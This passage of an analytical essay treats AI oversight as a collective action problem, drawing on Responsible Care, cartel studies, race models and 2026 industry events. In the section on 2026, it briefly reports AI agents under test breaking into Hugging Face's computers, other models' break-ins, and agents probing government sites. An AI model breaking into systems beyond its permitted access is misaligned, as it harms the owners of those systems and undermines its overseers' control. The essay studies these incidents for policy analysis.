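Firms can also repair their reputation without changing their conduct. King and Lenox observed in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a trade association can protect its members by changing what people think of them. A fishermen's association, by contrast, has to leave fish in the water, because publicity cannot replenish the stock.

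### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, launched a programme called Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes set out what a company should have in place, such as a plan for emergencies, but let each company choose its own targets. The code on pollution asked for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying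 how much, so a company could meet it by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress. Antitrust law limits the penalties that rivals may impose on one another. The association could expel members but had expelled none. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox tested the programme with the reports that American factories must make to the government on their releases of toxic chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and gave more weight to chemicals that companies must by law report in smaller spills. Companies must report a spill of just one pound of arsenic, so a pound of it counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would usually emit, and measured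 how far each plant was above or below that figure.

Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as were those that made mainly chemicals. This fits Olson's theory, since they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But members tended to pollute more than similar companies that stayed out.

Members improved no faster than non-members between 1990 and 1996, and on the main measure they improved more slowly, by about a ninth of the usual spread in annual improvement among firms. The gap was not statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, but that test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period. After the programme began in 1990, non-members' annual rate of reduction in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, other things being equal, and members' rose by about 2.

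The evidence that the programme did no good is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. King and Lenox suggested that members might have reported their emissions more fully at the start, or that the programme might have turned public attention to companies that had not joined. Their statistical models also explained little of the variation between firms, because emissions tend to fall suddenly when a plant installs new equipment. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

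Responsible Care may have improved the chemical industry's reputation more than it reduced air pollution. In 2008 Barnett and King reported that an accident at one chemical company had lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the programme began. Investors may have believed that the member companies had become safer, or that the industry had become better at protecting itself from regulation.

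### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. The requirement took effect in 2005, and each company had to pass audits at its headquarters and at some of its plants by the end of 2007.

Two studies using data from 1996 to 2010 found that certification had no detectable effect on pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants, and found no discernible effect on emissions on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents.

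The auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. In a 2013 draft of their study, Vidovic and colleagues noted that government rules covered 13 per cent of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. Non-members therefore had to do much of what the auditors were checking. Outside audits can sometimes help, however. The same draft cites two careful studies which found that plants certified under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, cut their pollution more than uncertified plants.

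The programme had looked better on accidents even before certification. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. By their main estimate, membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the figure was 0.66 accidents. The estimates differ more than fourfold because they correct differently for companies choosing whether to join, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

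If membership did prevent accidents without reducing pollution, self-interest may explain the difference. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, so a manager who learns at an association meeting how to prevent one has good reason to use the advice. Toxic emissions within legal limits cost the company much less. If so, the programme worked mainly by giving companies information they already wanted, as INPO does when it passes on the lessons of a stuck valve.

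### How cartels last

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to raise prices or divide up a market. Such agreements are illegal in most rich countries, so members cannot sue a partner who breaks one and have to enforce it themselves. Each member also has a strong incentive to cheat, because it can take the others' customers by secretly undercutting them.

Suppose that *n* equal firms share a monopoly profit of 1 per period, and that a firm which undercuts the rest takes the whole profit once, after which competition reduces everyone's profit to zero. With *w* again the weight a firm puts on the next period, keeping to the agreement pays if

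(1/*n*)/(1 − *w*) ≥ 1,

that is, if *w* is at least 1 − 1/*n*. A firm that discounts next year's profit by 10 per cent has a *w* of 0.9 if cheating takes a year to discover, which is enough to sustain a cartel of up to ten firms. If discovery takes three years, *w* falls to 0.73 and the limit is three firms. A firm with only an even chance of surviving the year has a *w* of 0.45, too low for a cartel of two.

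Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 years, and fewer than one in ten broke up within two years. They had between 2 and 35 members, with an average of 7.4. The sample includes only cartels that the authorities caught, so it leaves out any that have never come to light and probably many that collapsed too quickly to attract attention.

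| What members did | Share of cartels | Risk of collapse from within |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanged data on sales, output and prices | 80% | No clear difference |
| Divided up territories or customers | 80% | No clear difference |
| Agreed in advance how to compensate each other | About a third | Lower |
| Used a trade association to run the agreement | 31% | Lower |
| Retaliated against a member | 19% | Higher |

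The members of the cartonboard cartel sent regular reports to a Zurich firm, which returned combined totals. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that sold more than its quota had to slow down, and if it was still well over at the end of the year, it had to buy vitamins from the others. This removed most of the gain from overselling without starting a price war. It also dealt with unintentional overselling, such as when demand was higher than expected.

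Most cartels, like the irrigators of Castellón, tolerated a little cheating or punished it lightly. Cartels that retaliated were more likely to collapse, but retaliation may not have been the cause, because members are most likely to retaliate when they already disagree about prices or shares.

Cheating was the main cause of collapse for only six of the 81 cartels. Others lost control of the market to outsiders, as the vitamin B6 cartel did when Chinese producers raised their share of the world market from 3 to 48 per cent in two years. A cartel was also more likely to collapse when one of its members could not cover its interest payments, as the formula predicts. General interest rates made no difference in this sample, but Levenstein and Suslow found in *Price-Fixing Hits Home* that American cartels were more likely to break up when real interest rates were high.

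Nearly 80 per cent of the cartels ended when antitrust authorities intervened. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has promised automatic immunity to the first member that confesses before an investigation begins, much like the offer in the story of the two suspects. But companies choose which cartels to confess to. When the French company Rhône-Poulenc was in trouble over a vitamin cartel, it reported a cartel in methionine that had lost most of its effect on prices because Monsanto, a large producer, had refused to join. It did not report another, in methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market. Some of the cartels the authorities broke up were therefore already failing.

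Cartels show that rivals can make rules, monitor one another and correct cheating without help from the state, and even while hiding from it. Their customers pay higher prices as a result. Ostrom's conditions help a group pursue its members' shared interest, whether or not this benefits anyone else.

### When rivals restrain one another

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* gives King's list of what effective programmes tend to have: outside pressure they can call on, such as the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a place for members to discuss and change the rules. Responsible Care always had meetings, and it had outside auditors from 2005, yet its results did not measurably improve. The auditors' reports were of limited use as long as companies had no consequences to fear from them and the reports described procedures rather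 than emissions.

King and Lenox proposed that self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", meaning people who can judge a firm's conduct but do not compete with it. Cartels can enforce their agreements without help from outsiders, who are either customers they overcharge or authorities trying to catch them. Each member receives a share of the extra profit every month, and the prospect of losing it deters cheating. By contrast, a chemical company that cuts its emissions pays now, while most of the benefit goes to people downwind. Someone outside the industry therefore has to make pollution costly for the company, just as regulators and insurers make it costly to run a reactor badly.

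Whoever penalizes a company has to know what it is doing. Cartels track their members' sales, and INPO's inspectors observe work in nuclear plant control rooms. Pollution was unusually easy to check because American law had required factories to publish their emissions since 1987. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

Self-regulation also has to cover every firm whose conduct matters. One outsider with enough capacity can ruin a cartel, and one reckless operator can get other companies' reactors shut down. The number of firms matters less than theory suggests, at least in Levenstein and Suslow's sample, where cartels with more members broke up no sooner than those with fewer. But most of those cartels were in industries that a few companies dominated, so the result may not hold where hundreds of firms compete.

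Competition for customers is the hardest condition to assess, because nuclear operators were also fewer than chemical companies, faced a stronger regulator, and risked losing their own plants. A price agreement removes the competitive penalty for restraint, since every member charges more. An agreement on safety can do the same if it binds all the serious competitors and they can verify that it does. Otherwise, a firm that keeps its promise pays for precautions that its rivals skip.

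## AI oversight as a collective action problem

Testing AI systems before release, monitoring what they do and staying able to stop them takes staff, time and computing power that a company could otherwise spend on making its systems more capable. The argument that competition will therefore erode oversight has five premises: oversight makes a company slower or more expensive; a rival that does without it gains customers or a technical lead; most of the resulting harm falls on others; each company gains by cutting oversight whatever its rivals do; and nobody can enforce an agreement to keep it. If all five are true, every company cuts oversight, even if they would all prefer that none did.

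Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, defends a strong version of this argument. He lists five similar conditions that he considers necessary and sufficient for a coordination failure, and argues that AI development meets them all and is harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons were. But two of his conditions are that each player does better by defecting and that enforcement is difficult, so accepting that AI development meets them means accepting most of the conclusion. Whether AI companies do meet them is still an open question. Dasdan's main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This is weak evidence about AI companies, which, unlike armies at war, share courts, customers and regulators.

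The most questionable premise is that each company gains by cutting oversight whatever the others do. If a company prefers to keep oversight when its rivals keep theirs, it is in an assurance game, and reliable information about those rivals matters more than penalties.

### Developers, deployers and states

The few developers that train the most capable models are a small group in Olson's sense, since each can notice when a rival releases a model without the usual tests, provided the tests are visible. The many thousands of deployers that use these models in their own work are a latent group, since nobody would notice if one accounting firm stopped checking its software's output. The leading developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and Barrett's simplest treaty model allows a coalition of two states.

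Accident risk is one of three things that rival AI developers share, each of which creates a different problem. It works like pollution in Hardin's account. A developer that skips a week of testing slightly raises the chance of an accident that could hurt anyone. It saves the same amount however many other developers skip testing, just as a factory does when it pollutes a shared lake.

Safety knowledge is a public good. If one lab finds a way to detect when a model is concealing what it does and publishes the method, every lab can use it. Olson's theory implies that labs will produce too little of this knowledge, though they will produce some because each needs it for its own models.

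AI labs share a reputation, as chemical companies do, so one lab's carelessness can reduce public trust in all of them. This gives careful labs a reason to restrain careless ones, but they may find it easier to rely on publicity.

### When the harm falls on outsiders

A family in Törbel that overgrazed the pasture lost some of its own grass, whereas most of the people an AI accident might hurt have no stake in the company that caused it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025, about 24 kinds of risk. The experts judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose models. They rated developers as moderately to highly vulnerable too, through lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation.

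AI oversight is only partly a collective action problem, since an agreement among developers would not necessarily help the public. Saeri and colleagues call it one because a developer that slows down bears the loss while society gets the benefit. Suppose five identical labs can each gain 4 by cutting human review, and each cut does expected damage of 100 to the world. The outcome depends on how much of that damage the labs bear, assuming they share their part equally.

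| Damage from one cut that the five labs bear together | Part borne by the lab that cuts | Each lab's result if all five cut | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | +1 | All cut, and would agree to cut |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | Each cuts alone, but an agreement stops them |
| 25 | 5 | −21 | None cuts |

In the middle row, a lab that cuts gains 4 and loses 1, so all five cut, and each loses 5 to gain 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the labs can solve with an agreement they can enforce. In the top row, the labs have no such problem, since together they gain 5 by cutting, while everyone else loses 485. Good monitoring and graduated sanctions would make matters worse here, because the labs could use them like a cartel to punish any member that kept its reviewers and embarrassed the rest.

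An agreement among the labs protects the public only if they bear more than 4 per cent of the damage. A company can lose no more than it owns. If five labs were worth a trillion dollars each and a disaster cost the world 100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of its output, they would together bear at most 5 per cent. A modest change in what the law makes them pay could therefore decide whether their cooperation helps anyone else. These figures leave out the managers' concern for their own lives and their consciences, which are also reasons not to cut oversight.

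### Models of the race

In the best-known early model of an AI race, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016, restraint is very difficult. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes the model. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, equal to its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, the highest score wins, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead of a single rival, and losing is also worth nothing. The rival will accept almost any risk to win, so the leader cannot stay in front with a safety level above 0.3, and disaster is 70 per cent likely.

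In 2019 Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued, without a formal model, that developers could cooperate on safety, especially if they trusted one another and shared gains and losses. *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues, modelled a race in which unsafe companies pay less and move faster, but only they bear the risk of a setback.

Since then some of the competitors have described their preferences. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". A player in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma would say this, since even in a prisoner's dilemma he gains when the others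 stop. The games differ in whether he would then stop too, which depends on the payoffs.

Suppose two labs are competing, and a lab that cuts oversight alone gains 4 by overtaking its rival, which loses 8. If both cut, they stay level and neither gains. Each cut also increases both labs' expected losses from accidents.

| Each lab's expected loss from one cut | Cuts alone | Neither cuts | Both cut | Keeps oversight while the other cuts | Game |
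|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 | −2 | 0 | −12 | −14 | Assurance game |
| 10 | −6 | 0 | −20 | −18 | Both keep oversight |

When the expected loss from cutting oversight is 2, a lab does better to cut it whatever its rival does. When the loss is 6, a lab does better to keep oversight if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. This threshold rises to 75 per cent when the loss is 5 and falls to 25 per cent when it is 7. The assurance game arises because being overtaken hurts a lab more than overtaking helps it. A lab may cut oversight because it fears its rival will, even when it would gain nothing by cutting if it trusted its rival not to.

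Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three possibilities in a model where two firms can change speed at any time and see each other do so. Safety research advances steadily, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If profits would grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms race, and safety research advances at half the speed of a racing firm, the two firms together do better by keeping pace with safety research when racing carries a yearly risk of disaster above about 5 per cent. If the risk is low enough, however, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk both racing and pacing are equilibria, and at high levels only pacing is.

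In this model, pacing is more likely when safety research is faster or firms are more patient, and less likely when firms can keep their progress secret. A firm that can conceal new capabilities for some months can build a larger lead before its rival responds, much as slow detection makes cheating more attractive in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that cannot start again once they stop. In this model, when news of a stop travels slowly, both firms may race until disaster is certain, because a firm that stops may get no timely response. Faster news does not always help, because it also lets each firm wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. At intermediate levels of trust, this waiting can undo an agreement to stop at once, until news travels fast enough for such an agreement to hold again.

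Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much competition might speed up three labs. They are developing AI from the point where it can automate machine learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Another month of delay gives safety research time to reduce the risk, but it also postpones the labs' earnings. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint profit would accept the delay if it cut the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe, by 0.25 percentage points. A lab in a race would demand a cut of

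*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* = 0.75 + 7.5 ≈ 8.3 points.

Here *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the monthly discount rate of 0.25 per cent. The first term is three times the common rule's figure because each lab counts only a third of the hazard it causes. In the second term, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning the market, and *π* is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. This term is large because a lab that waits falls behind two rivals.

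Under these assumptions the racing labs take 18 months and have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, while under the common rule they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race that fast, so these two figures are not findings. The model is more useful for comparing remedies. If safety research became a quarter more productive, the risk would fall to 63 per cent if the labs kept the same speed, but they would speed up and bring it back to 66. One lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a rule that bound all three.

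Both this model and the two-firm model include only the labs' own losses. A rule that also included everyone else's losses could justify going even slower.

### People in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave under such pressure. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, from 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it 1.5 steps and earned more points immediately. After the fifth round, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending before each further round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

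A winner who had played Unsafe in every round then faced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent risk of losing everything, depending on the group, and a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk. The table shows the average points for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
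| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, two players have no reason to agree on safety, since they do slightly better if both are reckless. At the higher risk levels, the race would be an assurance game if players had to choose once for its whole length. But they can switch during the race, and a single Unsafe move against an opponent who never makes one is enough to win the whole prize. In a race of nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that move raises a player's average score from 59 to about 99.

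Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction, but a 10 per cent group that the researchers added later played Unsafe somewhat more often than the other two groups.

The clearest pattern came from analyses that were not preregistered. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had just done so. The effect in the title is much weaker. Players who were behind took more risks only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and the result was significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113).

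People in the experiment tended to match their rivals, which makes one company's lapse more dangerous but also gives restraint some chance of spreading. The experiment left out the harm an AI accident could do to others. Choosing Unsafe could keep a rival from winning the prize, but a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reran the game with language models as players and extended it to more than two companies. The models' strategies were more extreme than people's and varied less.

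### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

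The argument from rivalry predicts this, but it fits an assurance game equally well, because a company that would pause alongside its rivals has no reason to promise to pause alone. The exception for a company with a large lead makes sense in both games, since it could stop for a while without being overtaken. Anthropic may also have found the old pledge hard to apply, worried about its investors, or believed that a careful company does more good at the frontier than behind it.

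Five months later, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models in July, announced in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training its latest models again, and the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

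These pauses count against Dasdan's December 2025 remark that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize", but they are weak evidence that companies will sacrifice their own interests. Each pause followed misconduct by the company's own systems, which exposed it to lawsuits, investigations and the distrust of customers. The companies may also have hoped to look responsible while politicians were deciding what to do about them.

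The August pauses also put the companies at little competitive disadvantage. In Gan's calibration, where arriving early matters a great deal, a lab's chance of winning drops from 33.3 to 32.5 per cent if it falls half a month behind two equal rivals. Neither company made its pause conditional on the other's, which suggests that each had sufficient reason of its own to stop for that long.

Companies would give up much more in a lasting slowdown. In September Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capabilities development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that critics warned of government intervention that would mainly protect established firms. The critics have a point, since a leading company may profit from a limit that holds back newcomers.

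For accidents severe enough to ruin AI developers, the evidence fits an assurance game somewhat better than a prisoner's dilemma. The developers' leaders say they would stop if others did, and Anthropic now reserves pausing for times when it has a lead. But no lab has yet had to choose whether to race ahead of rivals that had verifiably slowed down, and that choice would be the decisive evidence. For harms that fall mainly on other people, such as fraud or lost jobs, the developers are probably in a prisoner's dilemma at best, and at worst share an interest in cutting oversight, in which case only pressure from outside the industry will preserve it.

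### Firms that use AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the argument from rivalry to the whole economy. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions than people in areas such as investment and supply chains. A firm that insisted on strict human oversight would then fall behind and might eventually be unable to compete. Firms would also stop training people for work they expected to automate, so fewer people would be able to check the AI systems. As firms grew richer, they would use their wealth to influence the rules.

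Suppose each firm in an industry has sales of 100 and costs of 95, including 3 for employees who review decisions made by AI. The first firm to drop its reviewers raises its profit from 5 to 8. Once its rivals follow and cut their prices by 3, a firm that keeps its reviewers has to match them, and its profit falls to 2. When every firm has dropped its reviewers, prices are 3 lower and each firm earns 5 again.

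The fishing crews in the prisoner's dilemma ended up poorer after they all defected, but these firms end up where they started while their customers pay less, so the firms have no loss to prevent by agreement. The losses fall on the people harmed by unreviewed mistakes, and eventually on everyone if society loses the ability to correct its machines. The public therefore has the shared interest in oversight, but it is far larger than the group of deployers and harder to organise.

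The example assumes that the mistakes cost the firms less than the reviewers did. If unreviewed decisions lost each firm 4 in refunds and lawsuits, no firm would gain by dropping its reviewers. This may be why competition did not make American reactors less safe. Competition threatens oversight most where mistakes are rare, take a long time to appear or harm only others. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not count firms that have suffered for keeping their reviewers, so their argument gives a reason to expect the problem but does not measure its extent.

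A firm that knew its rivals were keeping their reviewers would still gain by dropping its own, so the firms are not in an assurance game. A rule requiring every firm to keep its reviewers would leave each with its original profit of 5, so an industry has little reason to resist such a rule unless it competes with firms in countries without one.

### Rival governments

Governments bear more of the harm than companies do, because the victims include their own citizens. Suppose a cut in oversight is worth 4 to a lab and does 100 in damage, 25 of it to residents of the lab's own country. A government that cared about its residents would forbid the cut, whatever other governments did. The main argument against forbidding it is that a rival state would then win the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

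In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that racing is not in a state's own interest, because it increases several risks, its benefits may be smaller than its supporters claim, and it makes opponents more likely to race. By contrast, Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a shared catastrophe does not deter racers, however severe it is, because they would suffer it whether they raced or waited.

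A simplified version of the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows what this disagreement depends on. Two equally strong states can each pause, which here means developing AI only as fast as full safety allows, or race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Each state's payoff is 1 for winning safely, 0 for losing and −*C* for a catastrophe. A state that races always beats one that pauses, and two states that make the same choice are equally likely to win.

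| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| Race | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If the rival is certain to race, the loss from catastrophe is the same whether a state races or pauses, so racing is better by 0.425 however large *C* is. This is Tan's result, and it depends on his assumptions that the race is already under way and that the loser gets almost nothing. If the rival pauses, a state risks catastrophe only by racing, and pausing is better once *C* is above about 2.3. The states are in an assurance game above that figure and a prisoner's dilemma below it.

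The full model also allows for unequal states and for doubt about whether superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) is possible. It adds a case in which both states pause without needing to trust each other, and another in which the stronger state pauses while the weaker one races to catch up. Pausing is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage or when neither state is sure that the race can be won. Roussel and colleagues cite polls and expert statements as signs that people now think a loss of control would do more harm than they used to. These are weak evidence of what governments believe, and two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

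The United States and China are therefore in an assurance game only if both governments consider a loss of control more than about twice as bad as winning would be good. Neither can easily tell what the other believes, so it is safer to plan for a prisoner's dilemma. Even in an assurance game, each would need some confidence that the other would pause. A state that puts *C* at 4 pauses only if it thinks its rival is at least 63 per cent likely to pause, while one that puts it at 10 needs only 27 per cent. Greater fear of catastrophe lowers the confidence a state needs, but it has no effect on a state that is certain its rival will race.

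## Ostrom's conditions applied to AI oversight

A developer willing to keep its safeguards if its rivals keep theirs needs good reason to believe they will. Ostrom's eight principles describe arrangements that gave farmers and fishermen such reasons. Applying them to AI requires first identifying the users and what they share. For oversight, the users are the developers, deployers and states whose choices add to a risk everyone bears. This shared risk is Stern's idea of a common-pool hazard. Several writers have applied Ostrom to a different AI commons.

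### Commons of data and models

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses Ostrom's eight principles to classify groups that hold parts of AI technology in common. It distinguishes five layers: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. Members of a data cooperative, for example, can decide together who may train on their records. Copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but hosting it, documenting it and defending its licence take scarce labour. Garrido-Merchán argues that each layer therefore resembles a fishery closely enough for the principles to apply.

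This is a reasonable use of Ostrom, but it does not settle how anyone can oversee a developer. A data cooperative could satisfy all eight principles while the company that trains on its data tests its models carelessly. For models, sharing can conflict with oversight, because a commons of models does well when many people can download and adapt them, and each of those people can then remove the safeguards. Evaluation is the layer closest to oversight, since developers and regulators can share a good test for deception.

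Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, applies the principles inside companies where people and AI agents work together. In his model, rules such as graduated sanctions change the payoffs so that serving the firm pays better than serving oneself. He combines them with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which divides the change in the average of a trait into two parts:

average growth × change in the trait = covariance between firms + average covariance within firms.

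The first covariance is positive when firms with more of the trait grow faster, and the second is positive when people or agents with more of it do better inside their firm. Suppose the trait is human review of AI decisions. Half of an industry's output comes from firms that review and grow by 2 per cent a year, and the other half from firms that do not and grow by 8 per cent. The covariance between firms is −0.015. Dividing it by the average growth factor of 1.05 gives a change of −0.014, so the reviewed share of output falls from 50 to 48.6 per cent in a year. After ten years it is 36 per cent, although no firm has changed its practice. Good rules inside a firm can protect that firm's oversight, but the share of the industry's output under oversight still falls if the firms that practise it grow more slowly.

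### Boundaries

Clear boundaries would settle which companies may build the most capable models and let the group keep others out. Cost helps keep others out. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) noted in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that until at least the end of 2024 only a few countries and large companies could afford to develop such models. Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026, promising outside checks on their safety controls. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The group is smaller than the average cartel in Levenstein and Suslow's sample, but it includes no Chinese developer.

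High cost is a weak boundary, because nobody has the right to turn away a newcomer who can pay. It also protects only the current frontier. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, and the best of these models are only a few months behind. If the followers are four months behind and advance as fast as the leaders, a two-month pause by the leaders halves their lead. A six-month pause puts the followers two months ahead, and many of the people using the new frontier model have promised nothing. The gap may close more slowly if followers learn partly by copying the leaders, since a leader that stops gives them less to copy.

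A boundary around chips is more practical than one around models, because officials can count chips and stop them at customs. The United States restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, but enforcement is difficult, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes scrutiny of alleged smuggling.

The group of deployers has no comparable boundary, since any firm can join it by buying a subscription. States are easy to identify, and two of them host most of the leading developers. But an agreement between the United States and China would not stop a third country from inviting a developer to move there, so the principle only partly holds for states.

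### Fit and fair shares

Rules fit a village when its members adjust them to the local soil and rainfall over many seasons. AI models change much faster than pastures. Kerry and colleagues point out that a model's abilities can grow after its release when other people train it further. A rule that names particular tests or a model size may be out of date within a year.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has in effect made an argument from fit. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he implied the industry did not need to slow down together, and that he cited Meta's own decision to delay a model. On this argument, each company knows its models best, so it can delay one that worries it and release one that does not. This works for faults that would hurt the company's own customers, but for harm to outsiders it leaves each company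 to weigh its own profit against their losses, and a company that delays alone still falls behind its competitors.

Ostrom's second requirement is that users should contribute in proportion to what they gain. There is no generally accepted way to share the burden of slowing down. Suppose a leading lab trains its models with 100 units of computing power and its rival uses 40. If each cuts by 30 per cent, they have 70 and 28, and the leader keeps its relative lead. If a rule caps both at 50, the leader gives up half its computing power and the rival gives up nothing. The producers of the Raymond Basin could accept equal percentage cuts because each mainly wanted to go on pumping. A lab that is behind wants to catch up, so it has more to lose from a rule that preserves everyone's place.

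According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some smaller companies, along with lawmakers and regulators, have questioned whether legal protection for joint safety work would strengthen the largest developers. Customers could also face higher prices or a longer wait for better models.

The European Union has tried to match deployers' duties to their circumstances. Its AI Act places the heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Firms that use such systems must assign competent people to oversee them and keep the systems' logs. This is the clearest legal duty of human oversight that deployers face anywhere, and it doesn't burden firms that use AI to draft newsletters. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters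 Into Force* (2026).

Agreement between states is difficult because the leading state gives up more by stopping. American officials believe that they lead, and Donald Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested to The Straits Times that confidence in its lead also gives Washington more freedom to talk. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered a formula for dividing this loss.

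### Collective choice

Collective choice requires that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. Garrido-Merchán considers it the principle that most clearly separates a commons from a company, whose owners set the rules, and from a regulator, which applies a statute.

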